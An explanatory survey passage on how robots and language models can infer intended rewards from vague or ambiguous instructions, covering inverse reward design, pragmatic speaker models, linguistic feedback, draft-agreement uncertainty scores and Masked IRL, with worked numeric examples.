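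"Between 10 and 70" gives the same probability, 1/7, to each of seven answers. The speaker in the example isn't sure of the number but gives 40 a probability of 0.64. "Around 40" brings the listener closer to the speaker's probabilities, with a divergence of 0.65 compared with 0.89 for "between 10 and 70" (0 would be a perfect match). *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper with the full argument, concludes that a vague expression can be more informative than any precise range when the speaker is unsure.

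For a robot told to leave a gap of "around 40 centimetres", the same counting gives a reward of 1 at 40 centimetres, 0.8 at 30 or 50, and 0.2 at 0 or 80. The robot therefore prefers gaps closer to 40 centimetres, whereas a fixed range would make it indifferent between 40 centimetres and the edge of the range.

The right distribution also depends on what the word applies to. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) models "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago". It uses 16,800 ratings in which English speakers judged whether each expression suited an event that happened a given time ago. In the model, each expression has one fixed curve, and each type of event stretches or compresses the timescale.

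With their fitted values, "recently" gets the same score, about 0.53, for brushing your teeth two hours ago, having a birthday four weeks ago and getting married nearly seven months ago. Judgements about distance are probably similar, and one threshold distribution for "away" wouldn't suit both a laptop and a bonfire. Collecting ratings for every word and object would be slow. *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (2023) tests a quicker option, in which a language model directly estimates the threshold distribution for a word like "strong".

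Kenneweg and colleagues treat a vague word as having a sharp boundary that nobody knows exactly. The main alternative, fuzzy set theory, gives each case a degree of membership, so 30 centimetres might be "away" to degree 0.25. The expected reward is the same under both views, but the value of asking the person differs, because an answer can reveal a boundary only if there is one. If the person likes each extra centimetre a little better, there is no boundary to find, and the robot should treat the degrees of membership as the preference itself.

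### The written reward as evidence

A robot can be uncertain about what a finished reward function was meant to reward, just as it can be uncertain about what a sentence means. Inverse reward design, a method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In the running example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She pictures only lawns and dirt paths, so her reward doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route. The mistake is to assume that lava doesn't matter to Alice because her reward leaves it out.

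The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour, by the intended reward, in the environment the designer was thinking of. As a formula,

P(v | w, M) = exp(β w·φ̄(v)) / Z(w)

Here w is the list of intended weights, v is the list of written weights and M is the environment Alice had in mind. The term φ̄(v) is the list of average feature totals for a robot that follows v in M, and β measures how good Alice is at choosing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over intended rewards:

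P(w | v, M) ∝ P(v | w, M) × P(w)

M contains no lava, so the lava total in φ̄(v) is zero for every reward Alice could have written. The intended weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero in both the exponential and Z(w), and drops out of the formula. If the lava weight is independent of the others in the robot's prior, the robot's probabilities for it don't change. Its probabilities for the grass weight can change, because M contains grass and Alice's choice affected how much of it the robot crossed.

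Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners usually infer that some aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The robot likewise has to interpret Alice's reward by comparing it with the others she could have written. But it can't learn anything about lava this way, because none of those other rewards would have changed what happened on her map.

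This doubt has no effect on a robot that only maximises expected reward. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, the direct route takes six steps, two of them on lava, and a detour takes ten. The robot's posterior gives each lava step an extra +10, 0 or −10 with equal probability. These average to 0, so the expected reward is −6 for the direct route and −10 for the detour, and the robot drives across the lava. In the worst case, the direct route scores −26 and the detour scores −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined their posterior with worst-case planning.

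### The lava experiment

They tested the combination in Lavaland, a grid of terrain on which a robot moves in four directions. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. There were four versions of the problem:

- In the first, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, including lava, but the training map had no lava in it.
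- In the second, two sensors agreed about every square in training but disagreed about lava, which looked like grass to one and like the target to the other.
- In the third, the robot had no terrain features at all. It received 50 numbers per square, and the written reward was a formula fitted to examples of dirt, grass and target.
- The fourth used the same 50 numbers, but a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the written reward depended on the label.

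Robots using inverse reward design touched lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, in both the simple and the harder versions. In the second version, the robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors recognised. In the third, it avoided lava although the written reward didn't penalise lava and the robot had no feature for it. All the methods did worse in the fourth version. The classifier could label a lava square as a target, and the robot then reasoned about the reward from that label, without the evidence that the square was strange.

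The designer was simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles real people's mistakes. The method also assumes that errors are fairly random, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors to future work. Language models that write reward code may well make systematic errors, such as matching a word to the same wrong variable in every draft. The method can't find an error that already spoils behaviour in the training environment, because it assumes the written reward works reasonably well there. It works best on omissions that matter only when the scene changes, like the phone that FLEX's robot carried coffee over once the laptop had gone.

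*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) later gathered more evidence by having the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, instead of one that has to work in all of them. The method treats the written rewards as independent evidence about a single intended reward, so it multiplies their probabilities. A reward written for a map with lava would supply the information about lava that Alice's reward lacks. But if she forgets lava on every map, ten written rewards provide no more information about it than one.

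### Readings missing from the list

A posterior assigns probability only to the candidates it includes. If the person meant a phone at the far end of the table, but the robot's list has only "laptop" and "person", those two probabilities will still add up to 1, and more evidence may make the robot more confident in a wrong answer.

For example, the person might push the arm in a direction that takes the mug away from the phone but no farther from the laptop or from themselves. Suppose the probability of such a push is 0.02 if they meant the laptop and 0.001 if they meant themselves. If the robot initially gave "laptop" a probability of 0.6 and the person 0.4, it becomes 97% sure of "laptop", although the push was unlikely under either meaning.

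One remedy is to add a row for "something else". In this example, the new row starts with a probability of 0.1, which shrinks the other two to 0.54 and 0.36, and the push is assumed to have a probability of 0.5 if the person meant something else. After the push, "something else" has a probability of about 0.82. The robot still can't plan a path for it without a reward function, but it can stop or ask because its list is probably incomplete. The weak point is the 0.5, which is a guess about how people behave when they want something that isn't on the list. A simpler check that avoids this guess is for the robot to treat the list as unreliable if the evidence is very improbable under every reading.

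Another partial answer is to widen the list of candidates for the intended reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that these needn't come from the set of rewards a designer can write, so the robot can consider preferences that the designer had no way to express. But the candidates still need suitable features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour. A weighted sum of these values is unlikely to match what anyone wants, and the posterior will be wrong however carefully the robot calculates it.

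False confidence can also come from a wrong model of how people act on their preferences. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a result that, when actions are continuous, even arbitrarily small errors in such a model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred weights. A posterior therefore only partly resolves the objection. It is better than a single reading because it lets the robot represent the alternatives someone thought of, but a figure like 97% is conditional on that list of alternatives being complete and the model of behavior being correct.

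### Too much caution

A long list of possible readings can cause trouble for a cautious robot, because worst-case planning ignores how improbable each reading is, and a single far-fetched one can determine the result. If "stay away from the bowl" is added to the mug example with a probability of 0.001, and all four paths pass five centimetres from the bowl, every path has the same worst case, 0.05, and C loses its advantage. If the robot could also stay where it is, half a metre from everything, that option would have the best worst case, and the robot would not deliver the coffee unless the reward for doing so outweighed the difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

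A softer rule scores each path by its average over the worst readings that together make up half the probability, instead of by the single worst reading. On the original four paths this gives 0.30 for C, 0.27 for D, 0.20 for A and 0.10 for B, so the robot still takes C. Adding the bowl hardly changes these scores, because a reading with a probability of 0.001 makes up only a five-hundredth of that worst half.

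Cautious planning also depends on where the designer puts zero. Subtracting D's clearances from those of every path doesn't affect expected reward, since every path's score falls by the same amount. The worst cases do change:

| Path | If "laptop" | If "person" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| B | −0.45 | +0.40 | −0.45 |
| C | −0.25 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

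D now wins, because the robot is now looking for a path that is never worse than D. A designer who wants the robot to do nothing when in doubt can set the reward at the starting position to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this and two other reference points. The average behaviour in training worked best, and it makes a robot in doubt fall back on what it would have done in training. They think it worked best because their test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to vary.

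Caution still sacrifices some performance under either adjustment. In the mug example, C guarantees 0.30 metres of clearance from whichever object the person meant, while one correct answer to "Away from which?" guarantees 0.60. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect that using the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions will matter more than planning around the doubt.

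## Where the probabilities come from

The mug examples assumed a probability of 0.6 that "Stay away" refers to the laptop. A real robot has to estimate this probability. It can use a model of how people choose their words to infer what the speaker wants. It could also have a language model write several reward functions for the same instruction and measure how much they differ. Either method produces a number between 0 and 1, but that number can be a poor guide to what the person meant.

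### What else the speaker could have said

A reward function scores behaviour, so it can't score a sentence directly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, therefore use a grounding function, ψ (psi), to map each utterance to the behaviours it stands for. For "Avoid the rug", ψ returns all the paths that stay off the rug, each with equal probability. This is a broader sense of grounding than matching a word to a feature, because it links a sentence to whole trajectories.

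An utterance u is then worth the average reward of the behaviours it stands for, and people tend to choose utterances that are worth more:

P(u | R) = exp(β × average of R over ψ(u)) / Z(R)

This has the same form as the formula in inverse reward design, with utterances in place of written rewards. Z(R) now covers everything the person could have said, and β measures how reliably they pick the best option. Bayes' rule again gives the posterior:

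P(R | u) ∝ P(u | R) × P(R)

What the speaker could have said instead matters because a literal reading can be absurd. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but Jeon and colleagues argue that this would be the wrong response, since someone who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic reasoning. For language, the formula is equivalent to the Rational Speech Act model, a standard account of such reasoning.

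Saying nothing can also be one of the person's options. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on, and the same idea can give a probability for "Stay away". Suppose the robot has started along path B, which passes 0.10 metres from the laptop, when the person speaks. Silence means the robot continues along B, and "Stay away" means it takes one of the other three paths, each with equal probability. If the person cares about the laptop, speaking is worth (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.48 and silence is worth 0.10. If they care about their own clearance, speaking is worth 0.20 and silence 0.60, so they would have little reason to interrupt.

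The table gives the probability that the person meant the laptop, if the two readings were equally likely beforehand.

| Path the robot had started | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| B, close to the laptop | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| D, closer to the person | 0.46 | 0.28 |

The same two words point to the laptop in one situation and to the person in the other, which is probably how a human listener would take them. But the strength of the conclusion depends heavily on β. Increasing β from 1 to 5 raises the highest probability from 0.60 to 0.88 for the same words and scene. The designer has to guess β unless someone has studied how this person talks.

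The robot also has to guess the list of alternatives, because it doesn't observe the options a person had in mind. Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong guess may lead it to infer a worse reward. They also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. The formula also takes ψ as given, but they call working out which trajectories fit a sentence "a key difficulty".

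### Requests that reveal preferences

Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" wants a seat on one particular plane. If that flight is also the most expensive one on the screen, they could have called it "the expensive flight", and the fact that they didn't suggests that the airline matters more to them than the high price. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, turn this observation into a model in which the speaker's words serve two purposes:

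P(u | w, M) = α × P_action(u | w, M) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | w)

Here w is the list of the speaker's weights and M is the set of available flights. P_action is the probability that the speaker would use these words to pick out their favourite flight from the set. P_reward is the probability that they would use them to describe their preferences regardless of which flights were available. α sets the proportions of the mixture.

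Suppose a traveller is choosing between an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap Delta flight. The table shows three kinds of traveller who would all take the JetBlue flight, with a made-up probability that each would say "the JetBlue flight". The flight's airline and price identify it equally well, so P_action is 0.5 for all three. The posterior assumes the three kinds are equally common.

| What the traveller likes | P_action | P_reward | Mixture, α = 0.5 | Posterior |
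|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue, at any price | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| JetBlue most of all, but also low prices | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| High prices, on any airline | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Now the system has to choose between two JetBlue flights, one cheap and one expensive. With the mixture, it picks the cheap flight, since 0.33 is more than 0.17. With α set to 1, it would learn only from which flight the traveller wanted, and each row would have a probability of one third. It would then have no basis for choosing, because the travellers who like low prices and those who like high prices would balance out. Setting α to 0 would rule out the bottom row altogether, even though a traveller who likes expensive flights might still say "the JetBlue flight" simply to identify it.

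To test the model, Lin and colleagues collected a dataset, FlightPref, from pairs of online workers playing a game. One player, the customer, received a secret list of weights for eight features of a flight, such as its price, airline and number of stops. In each round, both players saw three flights. The other player, the assistant, could choose one or ask the customer to describe the flight they wanted. A correct choice earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and a request for help lost 20, so customers had a reason to give descriptions that would also be useful in later rounds. The dataset contains 2,568 utterances from 813 games.

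The models then read the customers' words and had to pick each customer's favourite from new sets of three flights. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| How the model treats the words | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Only as picking out a flight (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Only as describing preferences (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| As a mixture (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| As whichever of the first two works better in that round, chosen with hindsight | 62.9% |

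The mixture does about as well as a system given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the other five (60.2%). Its advantage over the preference-only model is small but statistically significant. The advantage grows during a game because customers tend to keep mentioning the same strong preferences, while each new flight they ask for gives some information about all eight features.

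The last row of the table suggests that a fixed α is too crude. Some remarks express almost only preference, such as one customer's comment that they "would never fly with delta and american". Others contain just enough information to identify a flight. Lin and colleagues give "i like the cheap jetblue flight" as a hard case, since it could express a general liking for JetBlue or just identify the best flight on offer.

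Grounding errors also carry over into the inferred preferences. The component that matches words to a flight chose the right flight 74% of the time. When the researchers skipped the rounds it got wrong, the mixture's lead over the preference-only model after six remarks grew from about two percentage points to six.

Two features of the test limit what it shows about probabilities. Lin and colleagues evaluated the models on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had communicated best. They also reduced each posterior to its average weights, then scored the choices those weights imply and their distance from the true weights. Two posteriors with the same average get the same result on both measures, so a model could score 59.1% and still be greatly overconfident.

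### Praise, criticism and silence

People also talk about what a machine has just done. The learner in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, which extracts a sentiment and a set of target features from each remark, assumes that the two are related by

ζ = w·f + noise

where ζ (the Greek letter zeta) is the sentiment score, f is the list of target features and w is the teacher's weights. For "Good job", f describes whatever the learner has just done. For "Top left would have been better", it describes the objects in that corner. The learner then finds the weights by Bayesian linear regression, which gives each weight an estimate and a standard deviation.

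In the experiment, the learner moved around a screen collecting coloured shapes whose values, from −10 to 10, only the teacher could see. Teachers often typed something like "pink circles" without praise or criticism. A literal learner gives that message a sentiment of zero, so it estimates that pink circles are worth nothing. The researchers built a second, "pragmatic" learner with two extra rules. It treats a bare mention as praise, with a score of 15, and after every remark it lowers its estimates for the features the teacher didn't mention.

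With live teachers, the literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score on average, the pragmatic learner 42.8%, and human learners 44.3%. The pragmatic learner's two simple rules about what people leave out therefore closed most of the gap between the literal learner and the humans. Unlike the artificial learners, the humans could also see their own scores.

The learners' confidence is harder to defend. Each weight starts with a standard deviation of 5, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. After the remark "pink circles", the literal learner estimates the value of pink circles at 0 and the pragmatic one at 14.7, but by the paper's formula both estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.7. In this kind of regression, the remaining uncertainty depends on the noise setting and on which features the remark mentions, not on its sentiment. A puzzling remark therefore removes as much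 uncertainty as a clear one. The researchers chose the noise setting by trying several values, not by measuring how often people's remarks mislead.

The rule about unmentioned features could also be dangerous outside the game. A negative weight in the game makes the learner leave a shape alone, but in the mug example, "Stay away from my laptop" would lower the weight on clearance from the person. If that weight became negative, the robot would be rewarded for bringing hot coffee closer to them. Inverse reward design is more cautious because it leaves the robot uncertain about features the designer never mentions, such as lava.

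### Instructions and descriptions

How much to read into a remark depends partly on how far ahead the speaker is thinking. A guide on a mushroom hunt can say "Pick that one", which helps at this patch, or "Blue ones are bad", which also helps at the next. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, call the first kind of remark an instruction and the second a description. They assume that the guide chooses the utterance with the highest value:

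value of u = reward at this patch + (H − 1) × average reward at a future patch

H is the speaker's horizon, the number of patches the guide expects the listener to visit after hearing the remark. Suppose an instruction leads to a reward of 2 at the current patch and 0.3 at an average future patch, while a description leads to 1.5 at the current patch and 1 at an average future one. The instruction gives the higher total reward with a horizon of 1 (2 against 1.5), but the description does with a horizon of 2 (2.5 against 2.3). The researchers' simulations, with nine kinds of mushroom and three at each patch, followed the same pattern, and speakers with a horizon above 2 used only descriptions.

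A listener can reverse this reasoning to infer what the guide knows about the mushrooms. If the guide is thinking only about the current patch, "Take the spotted red one" shows that this mushroom is better than the two beside it. If the guide is thinking about the whole afternoon, the same words suggest that spots or redness are good signs everywhere.

Sumers and colleagues tested what happens when the listener misjudges the speaker's horizon. Every simulated speaker had a horizon of 1, while the listeners assumed horizons from 1 to 10. Listeners that assumed too long a horizon generalised too far, and at future patches they did worse than a literal listener, which had no model of the speaker and took the mushroom the guide named if it was there and otherwise picked at random.

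The remedy was to treat the horizon as unknown and infer it together with the rewards:

P(w | u) ∝ Σ P(u | w, H) × P(H) × P(w)

The sum is over the possible horizons. A remark phrased as an instruction suggests a short horizon, while one phrased as a description suggests a longer one. This listener drew more cautious conclusions and avoided the damage.

The same researchers then tried the method on people in *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022). The 99 participants acted as guides, and each gave one piece of advice to each of 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 utterances. Each tourist was about to visit one patch that the guide could see and zero, one or three that the guide couldn't. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists with only one patch to visit and descriptions to the others, as the theory predicts. The table shows how well different listeners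 would do at future patches after hearing the advice.

| Listener | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Always assumes the same horizon (two versions) | 0.83 and 0.91 |
| Knows the horizon | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 |

Here even the listeners with a fixed horizon did better than the literal one. The simulation was a harsher test because all its speakers considered only the current patch, whereas only about a third of the tourists in the experiment had just one patch to visit. The simulation is still good evidence that the harm can happen, but it doesn't show how often it would with real speakers.

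Inferring the horizon worked slightly better than being given it, which can happen because people don't follow the theory exactly. For example, the theory predicts that guides will exaggerate when that leads the tourist to a better mushroom, but Sumers and colleagues found that participants often preferred a true description.

Participants chose their advice from drop-down menus, and the listeners knew exactly what every option meant. The experiment therefore shows how to work out whether a preference applies only here or everywhere when the words' meanings are already known. A robot that hears "Stay away" must also work out what to stay away from.

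### Agreement between drafts

Programs that write reward code usually have a language model write many drafts anyway, so it would be convenient if the differences between drafts showed how doubtful an instruction was. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, present a system, URDP, that calculates a score of this kind. It breaks each draft into components, such as a penalty for tilting the cup, and gives each component r an uncertainty score:

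U(r) = 1 − (number of drafts with a close match for r) / K

K is the number of drafts, and a close match has a similarity to r above 0.95. URDP compares both the text and the meaning of the code, and uses the higher of the two similarities. The tilt penalty's score is 0.1 if nine out of ten drafts contain it and 0.9 if only one does.

The method relies on self-consistency, the observation that language models tend to give the same answer repeatedly on tasks they handle well. URDP uses the scores to discard redundant drafts before training any policies. It also sets the weights through a numerical search guided by the scores, instead of having the language model choose them.

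On nine simulated robot tasks, URDP needed an average of 39.5 training runs to reach its best reward, while Eureka needed 68.7. On 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, URDP's policies succeeded 67.5% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Eureka with the same number of runs. The numerical search accounts for part of this improvement, but the scores also reduce computation. When Yang and colleagues removed only the filter based on the scores, the system needed many more runs to do equally well.

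Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, uses a closely related score:

U(r) = 1 − the higher of the textual and semantic similarities

In Mo's example, a four-legged robot is told to walk at one metre per second without falling over or jerking. The language model writes several versions of the reward terms for speed, stability and smoothness, and rewrites any term whose versions differ a lot. Scoring the terms this way let the system reach the same performance with 20% fewer training iterations.

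Both formulas measure variation in code and use no information about the speaker. Variation in code can be a bad measure of variation in meaning. For example, the correct expression for "Stay away from the vase" is `distance(gripper, vase)`, and the faulty one is `-distance(gripper, vase)`. They differ by one character out of 24, so a common measure of textual similarity, one minus the share of characters that have to change, gives 0.96. The two expressions would count as a close match in URDP and have an uncertainty of 0.04 under Mo's formula, even though they send the gripper in opposite directions. Both formulas use the higher of textual and semantic similarity, so a low semantic similarity would not change these results.

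Drafts can also use a word in the same sense but express it in different code. The expressions `exp(-5 * reach)` and `1 - tanh(5 * reach)` both reward the robot for getting closer to an object, but their textual similarity is only 0.53. Unless the semantic comparison scores them as similar, the system will report uncertainty about a word that has the same meaning in every draft.

A better measure might compare which paths the drafts favor. In the mug example, an engineer could score the four paths with every draft and count how many drafts give each path the best score. This would separate drafts with opposite signs and group together drafts that differ only in style. If six drafts out of ten favored A and four favored B, the split would at least reflect doubt about which path to take.

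Comparing the drafts would still not detect a mistake that they all share. Suppose the language model tends to put people before objects, and all ten drafts for "Stay away" measure the distance to the person. The component then has an uncertainty of zero, even if the speaker was worried about the laptop. Because the drafts all come from one model with the same tendencies, they aren't independent evidence of what the speaker meant, and generating a hundred more would only measure those tendencies more precisely.

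A high score isn't a reliable sign of error either. Yang and colleagues found that many components with scores above 0.9 were ideas that human designers hadn't used. Removing these components made the trained policies worse. Exploring rare components makes sense for a system that is searching for good rewards, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the component is wrong.

Earlier research had shown that models can be consistent about questions with more than one answer. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models number sequences with several valid continuations. In separate prompts, they asked for the next number and for the rule behind the sequence. Depending on the model, the number fit the rule 67% to 82% of the time on average, compared with 9% to 15% for random choices among valid answers.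 GPT-4, the most capable model, was the most consistent, which showed that it preferred one answer even though others were valid.

Bartsch and colleagues also found that one older model almost always gave the other correct continuations more probability than any incorrect one, so its probabilities partly reflected the ambiguity even though its answers didn't show it. In these tests the model always gave its most probable answer. URDP prompts for varied drafts, which should produce more of the alternatives, but only those to which the model gives some probability.

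### Look-alike pieces

A language model can also state its probabilities directly. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how well this works in a puzzle game. A human helper sees a pattern of four pieces and describes them to an AI worker, which has to find them among 24. The worker can't see the pattern, and the helper can't see the worker's pieces, so an instruction such as "Place the pink spiral piece at the top left" may fit two pieces without the helper knowing.

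The researchers prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 to estimate the probability that the helper meant each piece. They summarised these probabilities by their entropy, which measures how spread out they are, in units called nats. Entropy is 0 if one piece has all the probability, 0.69 nats if two pieces have half each, and 3.18 nats if all 24 are equally likely.

They then made the task harder by rewriting the instructions at four levels, from very detailed to vague, and by changing the other pieces on the board from clearly different ones to ones that resembled the target. The "vague" instructions left out identifying details and so fitted many pieces. That makes them closer to ambiguous commands like "Stay away" than to "well away from the laptop".

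| Change | Accuracy lost per step | Entropy added per step |
|---|---|---|
| Less detailed instruction (GPT-4.1) | 21 points | 0.31 nats |
| More look-alike pieces (all three models) | 12 to 25 points | 0.05 to 0.19 nats |

Vague instructions and look-alike pieces caused about the same number of mistakes, but the models' reported uncertainty rose much less with look-alikes. Vague instructions also made the models more likely to hold back from placing a piece, while look-alikes hardly did.

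This is because the models moved their probability from one piece to another instead of dividing it. Suppose a model gives the target a probability of 0.8 and shares the remaining 0.2 equally among the other 23 pieces. The entropy is 1.13 nats. If a second piece fits the description equally well, each of the two should get 0.4, which would raise the entropy to 1.67. If the model instead gives the whole 0.8 to the look-alike, the entropy stays at 1.13 even though the model now favors the wrong piece.

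Poelitz and colleagues found nearly this pattern. When they replaced distinct pieces with look-alikes, the model's favourite changed on 38% of turns with pictures and 46% with text descriptions. With pictures, 79% of the new favourites were look-alikes, compared with about 15% expected by chance. The favourite's probability fell by an average of 0.07 when the favourite changed and 0.06 when it didn't.

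This experiment measured the probabilities a model stated when choosing objects, whereas URDP's score measures agreement between drafts of code. But if a model gives 0.8 to the wrong object, its drafts would mostly agree with one another too, so there is little reason to expect URDP's score to do better. The mistake is also common in reward code, where a program may contain `marker_1` and `marker_2` or two similar lists of joint angles.

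A model of the speaker wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. In the flight game, both players saw the same three flights, so it was reasonable to assume that the customer chose words to distinguish one from the others. But the helper in the puzzle can't see the second pink spiral, so can't have chosen words to exclude it. A worker that assumed otherwise would look for a distinction the helper never intended. A robot has the same difficulty if its owner gives orders from the next room.

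GPT-4.1's stated probabilities were about right on average, but they only weakly distinguished correct placements from incorrect ones. In 554 placements from the original games, it chose the right piece 53% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 55%. The probabilities it gave to the words of its answer averaged 97%, far above its accuracy. When a correct placement and an incorrect one were picked at random, the correct one had the higher stated confidence 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the harder placements from the first two puzzles of each game, this fell to 50%.

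To find out whether such figures could still help people, Poelitz and colleagues showed recorded moves to 210 participants, who judged them from the helper's position without knowing which were right. One group saw an accurate description of the piece the worker had placed. Two other groups saw the same descriptions, some with expressions of doubt added. For one of these groups, the researchers added doubt only to moves they knew were wrong, and for the other they added it wherever the model's entropy was high.

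| What participants saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| Doubt added to known mistakes | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| Doubt added where entropy was high | 50.2% | 60.1% |

Well-placed expressions of doubt helped people catch mistakes without putting them off many correct moves. Those based on entropy seem to have put people off more correct moves than wrong ones, although neither difference from the description-only group was statistically significant. Of the moves the entropy rule marked as doubtful, 69% were wrong. About 64% of all moves were wrong, so marking moves at random would have worked almost as well.

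## Narrowing the doubt with demonstrations and questions

If the words alone don't show whether "Stay away" refers to the laptop or the person, the robot can watch a demonstration of the task or ask a question. Either helps only if the two readings would lead to different demonstrations or answers. A demonstration that stays well clear of both the laptop and the person fits both readings, as does the answer to a badly chosen question.

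### Comparing a demonstration with the shortest path

Masked IRL, the method of Hwang and colleagues, trains a reward network on demonstrations paired with instructions. If an instruction is ambiguous, GPT-5 first completes it. Its prompt contains a description of the scene, the instruction, the demonstration as a table of numbers, and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. Someone with no preferences would presumably take the shortest path, so any detour is evidence of what the person cares about.

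Suppose the shortest path in the mug example is B, and the person says "Stay away" while guiding the arm along A. Path A passes 0.60 metres from the laptop instead of 0.10, but 0.10 metres from the person instead of 0.60. The detour therefore fits "Stay away from the laptop" but not "Stay away from the person". If A were the shortest path, there would be no detour, and the demonstration wouldn't show which meaning was intended.

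The prompt also partly defines "away". In one of its examples, a path goes high above the table and directly over the laptop. The correct answer in the prompt is "Stay away from the table", because distance from a laptop is defined as horizontal.

Hwang and colleagues tested this step on six simple preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Each instruction left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's answer included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right a third of the time for a missing object and half for a missing relation, so the demonstrations clearly helped.

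GPT-5 could return more than one instruction, and its answer counted as correct if any of them was right. It returned 1.12 on average, so this generous scoring can't have raised its score much. The instructions came without probabilities, and Hwang and colleagues leave explicit estimates of uncertainty to future work.

### Penalising attention to the wrong things

GPT-4o then reads the clarified instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers in the state as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). This list of marks is called a mask. For "Stay away from the laptop", a good mask marks the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant and everything else, including the person's position, as irrelevant.

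The network learns from the demonstrations with the same maximum entropy formula as ALGAE and FLEX, but with an added penalty:

L = L_IRL + λ × L_mask

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

L_IRL is low when the learned reward makes the demonstrations probable. In the penalty, ℓ is the instruction, mⱼ is the mark for the jth number in the state, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to that number. If the number is relevant, 1 − mⱼ is zero and there is no penalty. If it is irrelevant, the penalty is how much the reward changes when that number changes. The penalty's weight, λ, was 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

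The penalty can fix a mistake from an earlier version of the mug example, in which a demonstration of path A fitted "go close to the person" slightly better than "keep away from the laptop". The probabilities were 0.66 and 0.60, so L_IRL differed by only about 0.1. Moving the person half a metre can change the first reward by as much as 5, because its weight on clearance from the person is −10, but doesn't change the second reward. With a mask that marks the person's position as irrelevant, the penalty would easily outweigh the 0.1 difference.

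A simpler approach is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, which works if the mask is right. But if GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the network has no information about where the laptop is, no matter how many demonstrations go around it. A penalty discourages the network from using the laptop's position but still allows it. One network learns all the preferences, so demonstrations with correct masks can still teach it how the laptop matters. The network also receives the full state after training, so a wrong mask for a new instruction can't remove any information.

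In simulation, Hwang and colleagues trained the networks on 40 of the 242 possible preferences, fine-tuned them on 30 others, and measured how often the learned reward gave the higher score to the better of two new trajectories. With perfect masks, both deletion and the penalty beat a network that received the instruction but no mask. With GPT-4o's masks, deletion did poorly, but the penalty still beat the network without masks. That network needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL.

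They also measured the precision and recall of the masks. Precision is the share of the numbers marked relevant that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that the mask marks.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Clarification removed many irrelevant numbers but did not improve recall, probably because when GPT-5 picks the wrong object, the mask leaves out the right one. For an ambiguous instruction, GPT-4o tends to mark several objects, usually including the right one.

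On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate than the network without masks trained on the ambiguous instructions. This comparison slightly favours Masked IRL, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of GPT-5's five rounds of answers.

### How much an answer reveals

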